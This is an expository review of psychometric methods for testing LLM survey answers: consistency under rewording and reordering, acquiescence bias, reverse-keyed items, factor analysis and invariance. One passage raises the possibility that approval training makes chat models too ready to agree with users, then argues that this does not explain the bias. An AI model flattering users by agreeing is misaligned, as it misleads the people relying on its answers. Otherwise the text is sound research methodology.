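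The rule is lenient because, if the human scores follow a bell curve, the lower boundary is 2.7 standard deviations below the average and only about one person in 300 scores below it. A model inside the boundaries can still be less consistent than a typical person. A stricter check would be whether about half of the models score above the human median, as expected if they were as consistent as people.

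Under the lenient rule, all 17 models were within the human range on the sexism and morality tests. On the racism test, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 4B fell below the range in all five runs, Llama 3.1 8B in three, and Centaur, a model trained on data from human psychology experiments, in one. Llama 3.3 70B kept only 41% of its answers on the sexism test and was still within the human range. The test has six options, and even a move from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" counts as a change, so a low percentage can reflect small shifts.

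The human participants took both versions in a single session, with other tests in between, so memory probably raised their scores and therefore the lower boundary. This puts the models, which had no such help, at a disadvantage. It is unclear how much this offsets the leniency of the rule.

### Similar numbers, opposite verdicts

Jung and colleagues had no human answers of their own for reversed options and changed punctuation. They cite earlier research in which such changes had little or no effect on people, and use 1.0, meaning that no answers changed, as the standard. Most models scored well below that when the options were reversed.

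The table gives the share of unchanged answers on the sexism, racism and morality tests, in that order.

| | Reworded items | Reversed options | Changed punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 17 models | 0.57 / 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.65 / 0.62 / 0.58 | 0.92 / 0.89 / 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.55 / 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.19 / 0.53 / 0.45 | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.74 / 0.38 / 0.62 | 0.54 / 0.00 / 0.47 | 0.93 / 1.00 / 0.61 |
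| Mistral-Large 123B | 0.53 / 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.79 / 0.90 / 0.69 | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 / 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.86 / 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.86 / 0.64 / 0.67 |

On average, the models were about as consistent when the answer options were reversed as when the wording changed, and on the sexism test they were more consistent under reversal. The paper still calls their reliability acceptable for rewording and low for reversal, because it applied different standards. For rewording, the models had to be more consistent than nearly the least consistent people, while for reversal they had to be perfectly consistent.

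People wouldn't reach 1.0 either. In the personality data that Chidichimo and colleagues used, people gave the same answer to word-for-word duplicates only 73% of the time. Reversing a scale can leave people's average scores unchanged even when many individuals change their answers, because some move up and others move down. If the 144 participants had also answered a reversed version, the results would have shown how consistently people answer when the scale is reversed.

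Some of the failures are still real. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 98% of its answers on the sexism test when the punctuation changed, but only 19% when the options were reversed, barely more than the 17% expected from random picks among six options. Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers on the racism test when the options were reversed. Random picking can't explain this, because with four options the answers would match a quarter of the time. The model more likely chose by position. If it always picks the second of four options, it answers 2 when the list runs upwards and 3 when it runs downwards, so its answers never match.

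Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers changed about as often when the punctuation changed as when the options were reversed, so most of the changes are probably ordinary randomness between runs. Its 0.62 on the morality test is therefore not evidence of an option-order effect, even though it is far from 1.0. For the average model, however, reversing the options lowered the score by 27 to 30 percentage points more than changing the punctuation did, which is a substantial effect.

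Changing the wording or order tests whether a model still gives the same answer. Jung and colleagues separately tested validity, meaning whether the scores match the model's behaviour.

### Changing the order of the questions

Question order can affect a model's answers only when the questions are asked in the same conversation, so it did not affect the results of Jung and colleagues.

The largest test of question order is *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026). It used the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item test of manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. In each of 250 runs, the model answered the items in a new random order, one at a time in a continuing conversation. The temperature was 0, so differences between runs came almost entirely from the order. For each item, the researchers calculated the standard deviation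 of the model's answers across runs.

Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Tosato and colleagues suggest that part of the improvement with size may be superficial, because larger models also gave more extreme answers, scoring as more agreeable and less neurotic, and answers close to the end of a scale have less room to vary.

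They call the remaining variation substantial. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 3 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. Whether that is a lot depends on how much people's answers vary when the order changes, and no people took the reordered questionnaires. The study's human figures are published averages and standard deviations of trait scores, which describe how people differ from one another, not how much one person's answers vary.

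Park and colleagues' participants repeated 58% of their BFI-44 answers after two weeks, which allows a rough comparison. If all the other answers had moved by one point, the standard deviation of one person's answers to an item would be √(0.42 / 2), or about 0.46, and larger moves would make it higher. Answering again after two weeks is different from answering a shuffled questionnaire, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. But 0.3 is not obviously more variation than people show, and Tosato and colleagues' claim that models lack the stability of people needs a human experiment to support it.

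Their other comparisons are more informative, because they set models against models:

- **Rewording.** With 100 paraphrases of each item on top of the reordering, answers varied more in the four models of at least 50 billion parameters. In the 19 smaller ones there was no significant difference.
- **Conversation history.** Compared with asking each paraphrased item separately, keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the 19 smaller models less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent.
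- **Reasoning.** Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering varied more than the same or similar models without it. This held for Claude, DeepSeek, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family.
- **Items rewritten for models.** Replacing statements such as "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects" did not make the answers more consistent.

The result for reasoning is surprising because thinking before answering might be expected to make answers more stable. Tosato and colleagues suggest that the models reached different conclusions because they justified themselves differently in each run. But the extra variation may have come from the sampling, with question order playing a small part. Reasoning models work badly at temperature 0, so this experiment used 0.6, and a model that writes a long argument makes many more random choices before it answers than one that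 writes a single digit.

The finding about conversation history comes from only four large models, but it fits *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a November study of how a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. The strength of that influence differed between models, releases and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation). A question-order effect measured in one version of a model may therefore differ in the next.

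### Do models react to the same changes as people?

As with repetition, a faithful simulation of people should be only as stable as people are. Survey researchers have known for decades that people agree more readily with leading questions and, in written surveys, favour options near the top of the list. The simulation should show the same shifts to the same degree, and its answers should stay the same under changes that don't affect people's answers.

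*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions based on Pew Research Center surveys. Some pairs differed in ways known to sway people, such as a leading phrase ("Wouldn't you agree"), a reversed list of options or a missing middle option. Others differed only in typing errors or scrambled letters, which earlier research suggests have little effect on people. Each model answered every question 50 times.

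No model shifted in the same direction as people on all five kinds of change that sway people, and every model reacted to at least some of the typing errors. The basic version of Llama 2 70B was the most human-like. The chat versions of Llama 2, which were trained further on human ratings of their answers, reacted less than the basic versions to changes in wording that sway people and more to typing errors. In 23 of the 29 cases where both versions reacted to the errors, the chat version reacted more strongly. People also tend to be harder to sway when they are sure of their opinion, but seven of the nine models showed no such pattern.

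These models are now three years old. Tjuatja and colleagues also collected no new human answers, so they could check the direction of a shift against earlier research but not its size. Later work is more mixed. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Rupprecht and colleagues in which models' sensitivity to prompt changes did resemble human response biases.

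A few studies have since made the same changes for people and for models. In September 2026, Chidichimo and colleagues used a dataset in which 64 people had answered yes/no questions about values in several wordings. The people gave the same answer to two wordings of a question about 85% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout did so about 90% of the time. The other eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did so 100% of the time.

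The result shows that a model can be too insensitive to wording to pass for a group of people. It doesn't show that newer models have overcome the problem that Jung and colleagues found, because the tests are too different. A yes/no question hides any change of opinion that doesn't cross the midpoint between yes and no, and the models received each set of five questions in one prompt, so they could match a paraphrase to the original beside it.

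To test option order, Chidichimo and colleagues used a question from the 2024 American National Election Studies about how closely people follow politics. The human comparison sample was 1,630 respondents, whom the survey had randomly assigned to see the options in one order or the other. Reversing the list lowered the share of people who chose the first category by 4.4 percentage points. Mistral Small's share fell by 10.6 points, GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by 0.3, Llama 4 Scout's did not change and Qwen3.8-27B's rose by 0.5. With roughly 800 people in each group, the human figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly nine points. On this one question, Mistral's shift looks too large, and it is uncertain whether the other models' shifts are too small.

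Vitali and Banaji used two versions of their scenario about the doctor, which differed in both phrasing and order of presentation. People rated Person X the same in both. GPT-4o's ratings were clearly milder in one version, with an effect size of 0.46 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings barely differed (0.07), but nearly all of them were at the minimum, so they could hardly have been harsher in either version.

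*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) randomised whether people and four models first answered about affordable housing nearby or farther away. The order shifted one of the study's estimates of the effect of distance by 0.10 to 0.37 in the models and by 0.04 in people. Only the models' shifts differed significantly from zero. As the study points out, this doesn't show that the models are more sensitive than people, because it didn't test the difference between them. The 95% interval for people was about 0.4 wide, so the human shift could be as large as that of the least sensitive models.

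According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), order effects are generally modest in humans but can be very large in small models. Reversing the response scale moved the average answers of Phi-3-mini, a model with fewer than four billion parameters, by about a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The study reversed the scale in half of the prompts so that a preference for the top or bottom of the list would cancel out in the average.

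Reversing the answer order in half of the prompts is easy and worth doing, but it corrects the average without making the answers meaningful. A model that always picks the first of five options scores 1 in half of the prompts and 5 in the other half. Its average is 3, which looks like a moderate person's answer.

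## Reverse-keyed items and misleading internal consistency

A questionnaire that measures no trait can still have a high Cronbach's alpha if some respondents tend to agree with statements and others tend to disagree, whatever the statements mean. Survey researchers call the habit of agreeing acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of the effect in people. One explanation is that people don't like to contradict the apparent authority behind a questionnaire.

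Early evidence on acquiescence bias in models was thin. Tjuatja and colleagues tested for it alongside four other human biases and found no consistent pattern, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* points out that this part of their test used only 176 questions. Later studies comparing forward-keyed with reverse-keyed items have produced much clearer results, although these seem at first to contradict each other.

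### How agreement alone raises alpha

Suppose a group of language models do not differ in personality, but some tend to agree with items and others tend to disagree. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, the agreeing models score high on every item and the others score low, so the items correlate and alpha is high.

Suppose ten items have a mean correlation of 0.61, the average that Meyer and colleagues found among models on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items. Alpha is then 0.94. If a researcher rewrites some items as their opposites, the models' answers stay the same, because they never depended on the content. But the researcher flips the answers to reverse-keyed items before calculating alpha, so each of these items correlates at −0.61 with each forward-keyed item. Items with the same keying still correlate at +0.61.

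| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Mean correlation between items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 5 | −0.07 | −1.74 |

Including one reverse-keyed item does little to expose the problem, since most psychologists would be happy with the resulting alpha of 0.85. With five, alpha is negative, which is impossible for a share of variance and means that the item scores covary negatively on average. If a trait had produced the correlations, respondents would have changed their answers to the reworded items, reverse-scoring would have undone that change, and alpha would have been 0.94 in every row.

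### Separating trait from bias

In their June 2026 study, Meyer and colleagues treat each answer *x* as the sum of a few parts:

$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \varepsilon$$

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), and *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The respondent's trait is θ, and *b* is their response bias, which is positive if they lean towards agreeing and negative if they lean towards disagreeing. The last term, ε, is noise.

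Over many items the noise averages out. The respondent's mean answer to the forward-keyed items, F, and mean answer to the reverse-keyed items before any flipping, R, are then

$$F = \theta + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad R = 2m - \theta + b$$

The trait raises one mean and lowers the other, while the bias raises both. Subtracting the two equations removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

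$$\theta = m + \frac{F - R}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad b = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

Take two respondents who answer a five-point extraversion scale.

| | F | R | Trait | Bias | Score from forward items only | Score from reverse items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Second respondent | 4.0 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The first respondent's trait is 3 + (3.8 − 3.6) / 2 = 3.1, and the bias is (3.8 + 3.6) / 2 − 3 = 0.7. This respondent agrees about equally with statements about being outgoing and statements about being shy. The second respondent has a trait of 3.9 and a bias of only 0.1.

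A test with only forward-keyed items would make the two respondents look almost equally extraverted, at 3.8 and 4.0. A test with only reverse-keyed items would put them at 2.4 and 3.8 after reverse scoring, so the first respondent would look introverted. Whoever chooses the items therefore largely determines how extraverted that respondent appears.

Sühr and colleagues had already measured the same bias in a different unit. Their "agree bias" is the mean score on forward-keyed items minus the mean score on reverse-keyed items after flipping. On a five-point scale, this equals F + R − 6, or twice *b*. On a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, they found an agree bias of 0.6 for GPT-4 and up to 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so *b* was between 0.3 and 0.75. The average for about a million people who had taken the questionnaire online was close to zero, but individuals varied a lot. GPT-4's bias was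 higher than that of 89% of them, and only GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 differed significantly from the human sample.

### The bias share

The same equations show whether respondents differ mainly in trait or in bias. If trait and bias are unrelated, with variances σ²_θ and σ²_b across respondents, F and R each have the variance σ²_θ + σ²_b once the noise has averaged out. Their covariance is σ²_b − σ²_θ, because the bias enters both with the same sign and the trait enters them with opposite signs. The correlation between F and R is therefore

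$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}$$

and the share of the systematic differences that comes from bias is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in the trait, and +1 means that they differ only in bias. At 0, trait and bias contribute equally. Leftover noise pulls the correlation towards 0 and the estimated share of each towards one half, making two groups look more alike than they are.

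The model is deliberately simple and can't detect every empty answer pattern. A respondent who answers 3 to everything gets a trait of 3 and a bias of 0, the same scores as a thoughtful person of average extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also point out that the model counts socially desirable answering as trait, because it means agreeing with the flattering items and disagreeing with the unflattering ones. A low bias share therefore rules out one alternative explanation for the scores but doesn't show that they are valid.

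### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

The IPIP-NEO-300 suits this test because 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. Meyer and colleagues gave it to 56 models, of which 46 were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 were proprietary. The models answered without a persona and at temperature 0. For each trait, the table gives the correlation between F and R across respondents.

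| Trait | 56 models | 51 models, without those that gave one answer throughout | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

People who agree that they worry about things tend to disagree that they keep their cool, but models that agree more with the first statement also tend to agree more with the second. The bias share was 81% to 90% in the models and 9% to 16% in the people. When the five models that gave the same number to all 300 items are excluded, the models' bias share is still about 78% to 87%.

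The lowest bound of the confidence intervals for the 56 models is +0.42. The intervals assume that the models are independent respondents, but several belong to the same family, so the real uncertainty is larger. This hardly matters because the gap to the human figures is so wide.

Misread negations aren't the cause, even though many reverse-keyed items contain a "not". When the researchers left out the reverse-keyed items with a negation, the correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08.

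Flattery doesn't explain the bias well either, because some of the 56 models lean towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing. Developers train chat models on human approval, which can make them too ready to agree with users, but this might be expected to push every model towards "agree". Each model's lean is fairly stable in direction and size within one questionnaire, and less so between questionnaires and choice tasks. The bias therefore doesn't behave like noise, and a retest would not reveal it.

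### Consistency falls as reverse-keyed items increase

If bias produces the correlations between items, a scale's apparent reliability should depend on its share of reverse-keyed items, as in the ten-item example. To test this, Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking to the five Big Five scales. The human sample for the new measures was 1,507 people. Most of the measures are questionnaires, but some are tasks in which the respondent chooses between gambles. Gambles aren't keyed in the usual sense, so the researchers used the option labels as the keying. The riskier option is B in some problems and A in others, so a respondent who likes risk switches between labels, while one who favours B keeps choosing B.

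In the models' answers, the share of reverse-keyed items in a measure correlated −0.95 with the mean correlation between its items across the 29 measures. On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced measures, the mean correlation between items fell to about zero and some alphas were negative, down to −0.52 on one of the choice tasks.

In people, the corresponding correlation was −0.41 (95% interval −0.68 to −0.05). People were less consistent than the models on the one-sided measures but clearly more consistent on the balanced ones. Some decline in consistency is normal, because people also have a little response bias and reverse-keyed items seem to be slightly worse measures.

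The balanced scales are more informative because reverse-keying half of the items largely cancels the bias out of the mean correlation, which then mostly reflects the trait. A value near zero means that differences in trait explain very little of the variation in these models' answers.

The choice tasks are weaker evidence than the questionnaires. In one task, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed problems also differ in whether the gambles involve gains or losses. People often take more risks to avoid a loss than to win something, so a respondent could treat the two sets differently for a sensible reason. Another task presented the options in random order to people but in a fixed order to the models.

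The pattern held in all ten of the study's ways of prompting the models, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. These methods included showing the earlier items in the same conversation, using the model's probabilities instead of its written answer, and reversing the order of the response options. Reversing the options for the whole questionnaire doesn't help because the bias still shifts every item in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for half of the items within a questionnaire, which might separate bias from trait without new items, but nobody had tested this when they published.

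### A large bias or similar models?

The models' bias share of 81% to 90% could be high because their traits vary little, even if their biases vary no more than people's. This is because the share is the variance of the biases divided by the combined variance of traits and biases. Suppose that people's traits have a standard deviation of 0.6 and their biases one of 0.2. Their bias share is 0.04 / (0.36 + 0.04), or 10%. If a group of models has the same spread of biases but a standard deviation of only 0.1 in traits, its bias share is 0.04 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 80%.

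The people's estimated traits spread widely, while most of the models' traits cluster near the midpoint of the scale on all five dimensions. So at least part of the high share comes from a lack of trait differences among the models. Explaining the rest requires looking at the size of the bias itself.

Meyer and colleagues averaged the absolute bias over the 14 measures that contain both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. It was 0.48 for the open-weight models, with individual models ranging from 0.15 to 0.99, and 0.09 for the average person. The open-weight models are therefore more biased than people, as well as more alike. Model size makes surprisingly little difference. Among the open-weight models, the correlation between the absolute bias and the logarithm of the number of parameters was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and none of these correlations was significant.

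The human figure of 0.09 somewhat exaggerates the gap between models and people. It comes from averaging everyone's answers first, so one person's tendency to agree cancels another's tendency to disagree, and a typical individual has a larger bias. The researchers prefer this comparison because a single person's estimate also contains noise, which inflates its absolute value, so comparing a model with the typical individual would understate the gap.

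### The proprietary models

The ten proprietary models also showed positive correlations between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, but these were weaker than in the open-weight models. Ten models are too few for a separate statistical test of such a correlation, so the study only describes this result. The models were three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok. Meyer and colleagues tested them on the IPIP-NEO-300 in April 2026 and on the risk measures in May.

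The proprietary models' absolute bias averaged 0.23 over the 14 measures, about half the average for the open-weight models. On the personality questionnaire, the median proprietary model was as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, about twice as biased on openness and extraversion, and in between on neuroticism. The proprietary models' bias differed significantly from that of the open-weight models only on agreeableness and neuroticism.

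The headline figure of 81% to 90% is therefore a poor description of the models most people use. If these models are about as biased as people on some traits and the correlations are still positive, the likely reason is that the models hardly differ in those traits. That would not be surprising, since their developers are all trying to build a polite and helpful assistant. The questionnaire would then be nearly useless for ranking the models, even if each one answered coherently.

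Someone who only wants to describe a single model doesn't need the ranking, and reporting that model's F and R separately is more useful. If F is 4.5 and R is 1.6, the bias is 0.05 and the answers are consistent, whatever the correlation across the 56 models. But this describes the model on only one questionnaire. The average bias for all 56 models was 0.30 on the personality scales and 0.51 on the risk measures, and even GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus gave noticeably different profiles depending on which items counted.

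### Personas give the opposite result

In August 2026, two months after the 56-model study, *Plausible but Not Valid* reported a result that seems to contradict it directly. When models answered as 30 Lithuanian employees, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively for all 31 models tested, as they do in people. The correlation averaged −0.52 and was weakest for GPT-5.4-mini, at −0.08. The formula above converts these values to bias shares of about 24% and 46%, although the conversion is only rough for questionnaires with few reverse-keyed items.

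The study also measured the shift towards agreement by averaging forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers before flipping, which gives *b* on a different scale. On average, the models agreed more than the human sample by 0.24 human standard deviations. This difference is small partly because opposite biases cancel out. The average distance from the human mean, ignoring the sign, was 0.36. Of the 37 models in this comparison, 29 agreed more than people, and the other eight, which include all six Claude models, agreed less. The values ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Nova 2 Lite.

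The two studies seem to conflict mostly because they treat different things as the respondent. Each row of data is a model in the 56-model study and a persona played by the same model in the Lithuanian study. Suppose one model's tendency to agree raises every score by 0.7, whatever persona it plays. For a persona with a trait of 2, F is 2.7 and R is 4.7. For a persona with a trait of 4, F is 4.7 and R is 2.7. The correlation across personas is still −1, the best possible result, because a bias that is the same in every row doesn't affect the correlation.

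GPT-5.4 is a real example of a model that followed the personas but also agreed too much. In the Lithuanian study, its correlation was negative, like all the others, but its average shift towards agreement was +0.89, the third largest of the 37. Someone checking a simulation therefore needs both numbers, because the correlation shows whether the personas' answers differ coherently and the average shift shows whether the model leans to one side.

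Personas also increase the variation in trait. They give the model a reason to answer differently as a manager who finds the changes at work very relevant than as a factory worker who doesn't. The 56 models had no such descriptions, and their answers mostly stayed near the midpoint. If the amount of bias is the same, more variation in trait means a lower bias share.

The Lithuanian study also put all 68 items in one prompt, so a statement and its opposite appeared together, while the main version of the 56-model study presented each item in a new conversation. This difference probably matters less than the personas, because the pattern across the 29 measures persisted when the open-weight models' prompts included the earlier items. However, the researchers didn't try that version on the proprietary models, which are the most likely to use the context well.

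The last difference between the studies is in the models they tested. Half of the open-weight models in the 56-model study had about 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, and four of the five that gave the same answer throughout had 8 billion or fewer. The Lithuanian study used mostly commercial models and large open-weight ones. Size alone explains little, given the weak correlations among the open-weight models, but the gap between open-weight and proprietary models suggests that better training may reduce the bias. Giving one set of models the same questionnaire with and without personas would show how much each difference contributes.

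Asking a model to agree less does not seem to work. When *Plausible but Not Valid* told six models to answer with the natural variability of a real person and not to be overly agreeable, their shift towards agreement rose from +0.21 to +0.33. Showing them the answers of three real people left the shift near its original level, at +0.18.

### Contradictions

Counting contradictions is a more direct check, and it works for a single respondent. Chidichimo and colleagues did this for pairs of opposite statements in the same personality data they used for duplicate items. They counted a contradiction whenever both answers fell on the same side of the midpoint, such as when a respondent agreed with both statements.

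People contradicted themselves on about 8% of the pairs. Llama 4 Scout, answering as the same people based on their demographic details, did so on about 21%. Rates across the nine models ranged from 0.5% to 24%, with Qwen3.8-27B the highest. An ordinary repeat test would have detected Qwen's inconsistency but not Scout's, because Scout repeated its answers to identical items more often than people did.

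A contradiction in this sense needn't be a logical error. Someone who is talkative with friends but quiet at work can agree with both statements. This is one reason the human rate isn't zero, and why a rate of 0.5% also departs from how people answer.

The contradiction rate depends on the trait as well as the bias. In the model of Meyer and colleagues, ignoring noise, a respondent agrees with both statements only if *b* is larger than the distance between the trait and the midpoint. The first respondent in the earlier example has a bias of 0.7 and a trait only 0.1 from the midpoint, so they would contradict themselves constantly. With the same bias and a trait of 4.2, they would agree with one statement, disagree with the other and appear coherent. Models that describe themselves or their personas in extreme terms can therefore have a low contradiction rate despite a considerable bias, and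 a model that answers 3 to every item has a rate of zero.

### When alpha is too high for another reason

Alpha can also be misleading for reasons other than response bias. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the forward-reverse correlations were negative and the shift towards agreement was mostly modest, yet alpha exceeded the human value in 79% of model-subscale combinations. The median difference was 0.05.

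The models' narrow range of answers, which the study gives as the cause, can't raise alpha by itself. If every respondent's answers moved halfway towards the average, all the variances and covariances would shrink by the same factor and alpha would stay the same. Alpha rises only if the items correlate more strongly than they do in people.

The study's other explanation is more convincing. The researchers hypothesise that a model reads a persona as one coherent type, such as "hardworking", and answers every question to match. Real employees are less consistent, and may like their job but dread the next reorganisation, or work hard at some tasks and neglect others. The hypothesis fits the researchers' finding that the models based their answers about disliking change largely on a single detail in the persona.

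Reverse-keyed items can't expose this problem. A model playing a "hardworking" persona agrees with statements about diligence and disagrees with those about laziness, just as a diligent person would. The forward-reverse correlation is negative, the contradiction rate is low, and the decomposition counts all of it as trait. To detect the problem, a researcher has to check whether items from different traits have also become correlated.

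## Whether the items form the same traits as in people

If a model answers from a single impression of a persona, several scales can each have a high alpha even though they all measure the same thing. In people, items from different Big Five scales correlate much less than items from the same scale. Factor analysis is the standard way to check whether this also holds for models.

### How factor analysis works

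Factor analysis tries to explain the correlations among many items with a few unobserved variables, the factors. For standardised answers, it assumes

$$x_i = \lambda_{i1} f_1 + \lambda_{i2} f_2 + \dots + \lambda_{im} f_m + \varepsilon_i$$

where xᵢ is the answer to item *i*, the f's are the factors, and εᵢ is whatever is specific to that item, including noise. The loading λᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between item *i* and factor *j*. If two items depend only on the same factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 imply a correlation of 0.48.

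Exploratory factor analysis fixes no loadings in advance. The researcher chooses the number of factors, and the software finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. Many sets of loadings do this equally well, so the software rotates the solution towards one in which each item loads mainly on one factor. When people take the BFI-2, the loadings form a clean block pattern. For example, the extraversion items load strongly on one factor and weakly on the other four, and the reverse-keyed items have loadings with the opposite sign.

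Confirmatory factor analysis tests a theory about which items belong to which factor. The researcher sets each item's loadings on all other factors to zero and checks how well this restricted model reproduces the correlations between items. Two common measures of fit are the CFI, which should be at least 0.95, and the RMSEA, which should be at most 0.06. Human data often miss these targets. Sühr and colleagues cite an average CFI of 0.79 for people on the BFI-2 when each trait is a single factor, and 0.90 when each trait has three narrower facets (for extraversion, these are sociability, assertiveness and energy). Researchers should therefore compare a language model's fit with the human fit as well as with the targets.

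### What has to be equal before scores are comparable

If *w* is a respondent's trait level and *x* the answers, measurement invariance requires that

$$F(x \mid w, \text{group}) = F(x \mid w)$$

where F is the distribution of answers. A person and a model with the same level of agreeableness should be equally likely to give any particular answer. Psychologists test this in steps, and each step allows more comparisons.

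| Level | What is equal in both groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The general pattern only |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts, the expected answers at a given trait level | Average trait levels |
| Strict | Also the variance specific to each item | The spread of observed scores |

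Claiming that a model is more agreeable than people requires scalar invariance. If training made models rate "I am polite" half a point higher than people who are equally agreeable in other respects, that item would raise the models' average score even though the trait did not differ.

The usual test fits one confirmatory model to both groups and checks whether forcing the loadings, and then the intercepts, to be equal makes the fit much worse. This only makes sense if the confirmatory model fits each group separately. Sühr and colleagues could not test for equality because the confirmatory model did not acceptably fit any of their language models' answers. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, also had to stop before this test.

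### Tucker's phi and its chance level

Tucker's phi is a simpler measure of how similar a factor is in two groups. If the items have loadings aᵢ in people and bᵢ in a model's answers, then

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \, \sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Phi is 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional. In *Not Yet*, Wang, Zou and colleagues follow the usual guideline that a phi above 0.95 indicates good similarity and one from 0.85 to 0.94 indicates fair similarity.

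The formula looks like a correlation but does not subtract the averages first, so phi is high whenever most loadings are positive. Here is an invented factor with four items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The item that best represents the factor in people represents it worst in the model, and the correlation between the two rows is −1. Phi is still 1.64 / 1.74, or 0.94, at the top of the "fair" range.

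To find what phi would be by chance, a researcher can shuffle the model's loadings among the items many times and recalculate phi each time. In this example, the average over all possible shuffles is 0.65² / 0.435, or 0.97, so the real value of 0.94 is below the chance average.

*Plausible but Not Valid* used this shuffling test on its Lithuanian data. On the work-engagement scale, phi averaged 0.86 across the models, which would normally count as fair similarity. But the chance level averaged 0.76, and 10 of the 37 models did no better than shuffled items. Applying kappa's correction for chance to the two averages gives (0.86 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.42. On average, the models reproduced some of the human structure, but much less than a reader would assume from the 0.86 alone.

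### The case for human traits in models

The most favourable evidence comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, who tested 18 models, including versions of PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT. Each model answered as 1,250 simulated profiles, which combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options. A biography might mention a favourite food and a job at an animal shelter, but it didn't name any trait.

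Every profile answered 419 items from the IPIP-NEO, the BFI-44 and 11 related questionnaires. The researchers put each item in a separate prompt and took the model's most probable option as the answer. Any correlation between items therefore had to come from the profile that the prompts shared.

Besides alpha, the study checked three kinds of validity. Convergent validity was the correlation between a trait's scores on the two personality inventories. Discriminant validity required that correlation to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Criterion validity required trait scores to relate to scores on the other questionnaires as they do in people.

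| Model | Same trait on two inventories | Lead over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base version | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Base models, which have learned only to continue text, failed almost completely. PaLM 62B had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67. Instruction-tuned versions of the same size, trained further to follow instructions, averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Among instruction-tuned models, the larger ones usually did better. Their scores also correlated sensibly with scores on other questionnaires. More agreeable profiles scored lower on aggression, and in Flan-PaLM 540B conscientiousness correlated 0.74 with valuing achievement.

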